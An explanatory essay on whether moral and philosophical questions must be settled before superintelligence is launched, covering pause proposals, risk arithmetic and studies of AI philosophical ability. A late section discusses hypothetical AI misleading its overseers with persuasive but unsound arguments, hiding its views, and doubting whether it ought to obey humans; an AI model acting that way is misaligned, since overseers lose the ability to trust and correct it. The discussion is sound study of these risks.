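|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 47% |

A temporary ban can do nearly as much harm as a permanent one if it lasts long enough. Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk. A ban with a 1% chance of ending each year would be worthwhile if it brought the launch risk below about 13%. A ban with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would be worse than launching today, even if the eventual launch were perfectly safe.

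For people alive today, even the 1% ban would be close to permanent. The average person has about 40 years left, and the ban would have a two-thirds chance of outlasting them.

### What would end the pauses people now propose?

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

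Pollsters can measure public support, and surveys of scientists can show roughly how much they agree, but somebody would still have to decide how much agreement counts as broad. The conditions also don't define "safely". Engineers might be able to satisfy the scientists if it means only that the system obeys people and doesn't kill them, but if it also means not creating trillions of suffering programs, the scientists would first have to agree about consciousness.

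Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computers that support it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has unlimited duration, although they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely. Unlimited duration is common in arms control and needn't mean forever. Countries can withdraw from the 1963 test ban treaty, for example, on three months' notice. An easy exit from the AI treaty would let a reckless government leave early, but making it hard to leave could keep every country in the ban too long.

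In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill hasn't become law, but if it did, a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary majorities with the president's signature. A small minority of countries therefore couldn't keep it in force, as they can with the whaling ban. But a US law can't prevent a launch in another country that doesn't want to stop.

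Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has chosen a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Bostrom considers this kind of pause the least likely to become permanent, because a company that waits too long loses its lead. The same competitive pressure makes the pause far too short for much progress in philosophy.

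| Proposal | What would end the wait |
|---|---|
| 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus about safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | No fixed date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress could repeal or amend it |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training planned for January, after work on security and alignment |
| Ord's long reflection | Confidence that the risk is low or unavoidable, or a safer version of the technology |
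| Dai's Long (Self-)Correction | Humans have corrected enough of their flaws to justify reshaping the universe |

Neither the Statement's two conditions nor Anthropic's aims of better security and alignment mention philosophy. Philosophy is central to Dai's condition, and Dickens's proposed pause partly depends on it, since the pause would last until we knew how to solve problems such as moral error. So people who join a campaign for a pause to get more time for philosophy could be disappointed. If engineers built a superintelligence that reliably followed instructions, and the public was eager for the cures it might produce, the Statement's conditions could be satisfied while nobody knew whether the programs it ran could suffer.

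Adding a philosophical condition would make the pause harder to end, but lawmakers could limit that danger by having the ban expire unless it is renewed. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided. A ban that takes a two-thirds majority to lift would continue, while one that expires every ten years unless two-thirds vote to renew it would end. The expiry rule protects people from a ban that survives only because a minority supports it. But it could also let someone launch a superintelligence while half the world still thinks the philosophical questions are open, and a later vote might not be able to reverse that.

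## Could the philosophy be done after advanced AI arrives?

The case for requiring solved philosophy before advanced AI depends on people needing the answers before launch. If they could launch a superintelligence with the questions still open, and find and act on the answers later, they would gain very little by waiting.

Suppose that launching advanced AI today has a 20% chance of building in a disastrous philosophical mistake. If philosophers reduced the remaining risk by 1% each year, they would need a century to bring it down to about 7%. If people instead launched immediately and had a 90% chance of noticing and correcting any such mistake in time, the risk of an uncorrected mistake would be 2%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would still be able to correct a mistake, and whether AI would help them recognize it as one.

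### The case for leaving it until later

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important but didn't. If someone else would have proved the same theorem ten years later, the winner's contribution is only that the world had it ten years sooner. Likewise, if a superintelligence could explain free will in an afternoon, a philosopher who explains it shortly beforehand has achieved very little. Bostrom suggests leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors and working on the problems we must solve to have such successors.

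That still leaves some philosophy to do first, because someone with a mistaken idea of good reasoning could build a successor that reasons badly and believe it reasons well.

In his 2019 exchange with Dai, Shah argued that an AI that accepts correction could help its overseers with philosophy, including metaphilosophy. Anything people could do about these problems now should be easier with such an AI. Overseers who want to be cautious but don't know how could ask it for help. Dai worried that an AI might corrupt its overseers' values merely by asking them questions. For example, someone who spends an evening discussing whether to have their jealousy removed might come away with different values. Shah replied that the AI could hold back such questions while it helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted.

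In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill describes what people could aim for if they don't yet know which future is best. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have a terrible record, and that a piecemeal approach gives us no way to decide whether to speed AI up for the sake of cures or slow it down for the sake of wisdom. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures that remain possible, and debates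 in which better arguments win over time.

People could create most of this without settling any deep philosophical question. The exception is the item about better arguments, which requires a way to tell better arguments from more persuasive ones. The trusted-method version of the solved-philosophy requirement demands the same thing. MacAskill also wants these structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which would be a form of lock-in if a society had designed its debates badly.

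### How good at philosophy could AI become?

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and offers three reasons for optimism.

AIs could do centuries of philosophical work while engineers were still waiting for experimental results, because questions such as Newcomb's problem can be studied without a laboratory. That speed is no reason to expect the answers to be correct, and people may also be slow to act on them. Stefan Torges writes in *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026), an essay for Forethought, that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". For example, a farmer might read every argument about animal suffering in a weekend and still need years to become someone who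 would give up the farm.

Another reason is that humans already know things they can't verify. We know, for example, that the universe is billions of years old, not five minutes old with fake memories and fossils. Our ancestors acquired some philosophical ability even though evolution selected them for having children, not for being right about metaphysics. AIs whose makers aim for this ability should do better. Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that only a conscious being can understand why pain is bad, and replies that we could build conscious AIs to do the moral philosophy. But to do that deliberately, we would have to know which programs are conscious, which is one of the questions we wanted the AIs to answer.

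The last reason is that advanced AI would provide an enormous amount of intelligent labor for inventing better ways to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this may be circular, since designing a reliable method might require answers to the questions it is meant to settle.

The post describes two possible methods. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' favorite conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This relies on most of us being able to recognize better philosophy than we can write. For example, a student can see that Derek Parfit was a great moral philosopher without being able to write like him. But a chess beginner can't tell a grandmaster's best move from a strong master's second-best one, and philosophical graders may have the same limitation.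 In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Another worry raised in the podcast is that people might reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposed the other method. Researchers would train several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple principles. The researchers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematical problems, and then ask the most accurate ones the philosophical questions. But two AIs could predict the weather equally well and still disagree about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. Shulman's method also requires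 superintelligences to exist already, so it cannot provide the answers before one is built.

If AIs only become like very sharp human philosophers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would still make wiser decisions than we do, but would probably disagree with one another as human philosophers do, so we would lose most of the value the future could have had.

### Is philosophy just another science?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. It isn't a natural science, but neither is mathematics. He also thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than through a few geniuses. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) concludes that if AI can automate the other sciences, it can automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts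 of a problem at once.

The post's author nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai points out that mathematicians have axioms for nearly all of mathematics, and that theorists have a rough formal model of scientific reasoning called Solomonoff induction, which favors the simplest programs that fit the data. Nobody has anything similar for philosophy. Dai asks why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, we understand its methods so much less well.

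The lack of a formal theory can't be decisive, because mathematicians made progress for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory. But they could check one another's proofs, whereas in philosophy, as a commenter on the post said, it is easy to get stuck in wrong answers because "reality doesn't push back".

### What current systems can do

In 2026, AI systems proved major mathematical results, and programs such as Lean could check many of the proofs step by step.

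A program like Lean can check whether a philosophical conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers rarely disagree about that. It can't check whether the premises are true. Someone who rejects the premise "anything that behaves as if it is in pain is in pain" won't be persuaded by a proof of what follows from it.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure philosophical ability. They define a conceptual question as one with no accessible true answer and no agreed method, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. They contrast these with mathematical questions, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Since they couldn't grade conclusions, they graded criticisms of arguments. Their dataset contains 951 criticisms on topics such as ethics, decision theory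 and the mind, which experts rated for qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength.

One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim enters with the second premise, since the first only describes what somebody believes. A bad criticism of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this criticism overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

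On the 209 criticisms that two of the experts both rated, the second expert's scores differed from the first's by 0.139 on a combined measure of error. The best model, GPT-5, differed by 0.208. Models that "think" at length before answering did no better overall. Extra thinking slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of the criticisms and slightly worsened Claude Sonnet 4's. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If so, AI could get much better at science without getting much better at philosophy.

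These models are more than a year old, though, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Even in 2025, Cooper and colleagues thought the top models were getting close to experts. Their results also offer some encouragement for the escalating ladder. After hours of discussion, their human raters had only three large disagreements left on a test set of 52 criticisms. In one case, they largely agreed about how strong a criticism was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. But the raters were a few people who worked together, and philosophers with more varied views might agree less.

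*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a result more favorable to AI. Each year from 2023 to 2025, philosophy scholars and students wrote questions meant to distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophy professors and one of OpenAI's models answered them, and the scholars and students rated the answers out of 5 without knowing who had written them.

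| Year | Model | Average score for AI | Average score for professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI scored higher on every quality the raters judged, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, the same raters insisted that AI couldn't really think philosophically. They may have been defending their profession or noticed something that a single written answer doesn't reveal. One of them complained that an AI defending its view of free will just kept returning to its original points.

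The study began with only 16 raters, more than half of them students, and had lost four by the end. Each professor answered one question a year for 40 yuan, about six dollars, so some may not have tried very hard. Most importantly, the raters judged the answers' quality as philosophy, and a well-argued answer can still reach a false conclusion.

There is little other evidence. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments, and the five families of models tested on it had the most trouble judging the quality of arguments. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning, and describes it as a first step. Reviews of the field show how thin the evidence is. *LLMs4All* (2025) lists Project Gutenberg as a benchmark for philosophy,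 although it is an online library with no test questions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) still cites a study in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

AI may already be a good research assistant. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. But none of this evidence shows that an AI can find the right answer to an open philosophical question, and people would be relying on that ability if they launched advanced AI first and did the philosophy later.

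### Would people know if AI was misleading them?

Dai asked Shah how we would know whether AIs that seemed to be helping with philosophy were really helping or pushing us "off the rails". A bad theory of bridges eventually produces a bridge that falls down, but if an AI falsely convinced its overseers that digital minds can't suffer, no visible failure would expose the error, and they might think they had solved the problem.

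Even without malice, an AI trained on which answers people approve of might learn to give arguments that people find convincing, whether or not they are sound. A company whose profits depend on digital workers would probably be especially easy to convince that those workers feel nothing.

A philosopher who works on AI safety suggested to Dai that AIs could avoid this by mapping the debate and leaving people to decide. The map would set out every view, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. This could help a great deal, since a human philosopher may spend a whole career on a small part of such a map. But the map would grow very quickly. If every claim has three good objections, the tenth level alone contains 59,049, and reading them at one a minute for eight hours a day would take about four months. Dai also pointed out that philosophers who have read the same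 arguments still reach different conclusions. Busy people would be tempted to ask the AI which side was right.

Dai identified another problem in 2026: making an AI obedient might make it worse at philosophy. Philosophers don't agree on whether objective moral truths exist, so a competent AI should be unsure too. If they do exist, the AI may have a duty to act on them even when its makers want something else. An AI that reasons well should therefore have some doubt about whether it ought to do what humans want. If its makers train that doubt away, they may teach it to avoid certain lines of thought, to adopt whichever moral theory makes obedience look safest, or to hide what it thinks.

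In reply, a commenter suggested dividing the work. One system could do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, while others followed instructions. Similarly, a junior doctor can think her senior colleague is wrong about euthanasia and still accept being overruled, partly because she knows she might be wrong. However, it is harder to justify deferring to someone who knows much less than you do, as a superintelligence would have to do with us. Dividing the work therefore looks more promising for AIs around human level.

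### Will philosophy keep up with technology?

Shah agreed that technology would probably advance faster than philosophy, as it does now, but he asked whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have anyway. He thought AI might even make it grow more slowly, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave a lot of room for improvement, and because AIs can learn from the large amount of philosophical writing online.

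Dai answered that there is far more scientific than philosophical writing and that scientists can test an AI's ideas by experiment, so companies can train AI much harder in science before it goes wrong. Companies also invest in abilities that customers will pay for. A drug company might pay a lot for an AI that designs molecules, but very few people would pay much for a better theory of personal identity. Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. AI's progress in mathematics since then fits Dai's prediction better than Shah's, though nobody has measured progress in philosophy well enough to compare the two fields.

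A widening gap matters because new technology raises philosophical questions that people must answer quickly. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Dai imagines a well-meaning superintelligence that must quickly decide which bargains to strike with rival AIs, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself. It can't simply ask its users, who may be bad at philosophy.

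Deferral therefore works for some questions and not for others. People could leave the question of how best to use distant galaxies open for a thousand years after the launch. But a company that plans to run a billion copies of its new system on the first day needs to know by then whether they can suffer. It could delay running them, or run only a few, if its competitors did the same. Dai also talks about "illegible problems", which Forethought describes on its page for a 2026 interview as crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. People can't plan to answer a question later if they don't know it exists.

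### Using limited AI while holding back superintelligence

People could build AI that is good enough to help with philosophy, stop there, and launch a superintelligence only when the answers are good enough. They then wouldn't have to choose between doing the philosophy first and doing it afterward. Dickens considered a similar plan, with a human-level AI assistant, but decided that an earlier pause would be easier.

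If AI assistants sped up philosophy, the wait would be much shorter. In the earlier example, the risk of a disastrous mistake started at 20% and fell by 1% a year, with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The best wait was 79 years, and the chance of success was 84%. If AI assistants made the risk of a mistake fall by 10% a year instead, the best wait would be about 29 years and the chance of success about 96%.

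But the same assistants could help people design weapons. If they raised the background risk tenfold, to 1% a year, the best wait would be about eight years and the chance of success would drop back to 84%. In this model, speeding up philosophy and danger by the same factor makes everything happen sooner without changing the chance of success. Limited AI helps if it speeds up philosophy more than it increases the danger, which is close to what Shah and Dai were arguing about.

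There may also be no safe point at which to stop AI development and finish the philosophy. If only a superintelligence can settle the hardest questions, limited assistants won't be enough, although Bentham's Bulldog expects upgraded versions of today's models to do somewhat better than the best human philosophers. But if Williamson is right, systems that can already prove major theorems should soon be able to do serious philosophy, and people could hold back superintelligence without losing much.

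People could find out which is true during the pause. To test an AI on the question of slavery, researchers could train it only on texts written before 1700, though it might copy the few people who had condemned slavery by then. They could also compare the answers of AIs trained in very different ways, though the AIs might all have learned the same mistakes from human writing.

Whether this middle course escapes the indefinite-delay objection depends on the rule for ending the pause. Waiting until we are "on stable ground philosophically", in Dickens's phrase, could take forever, because AI assistants might produce more and more arguments without any agreement on which are right. A marginal rule, which ends the pause when more time is unlikely to help, could end it even without agreement. If twenty years of work with AI had brought no progress on consciousness and no sign of a better method,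 that would be strong evidence that another twenty wouldn't help. Some people would then want to launch a superintelligence. Others would say that if even the assistants can't answer these questions, nobody should trust a superintelligence to answer them after it is too late to object.
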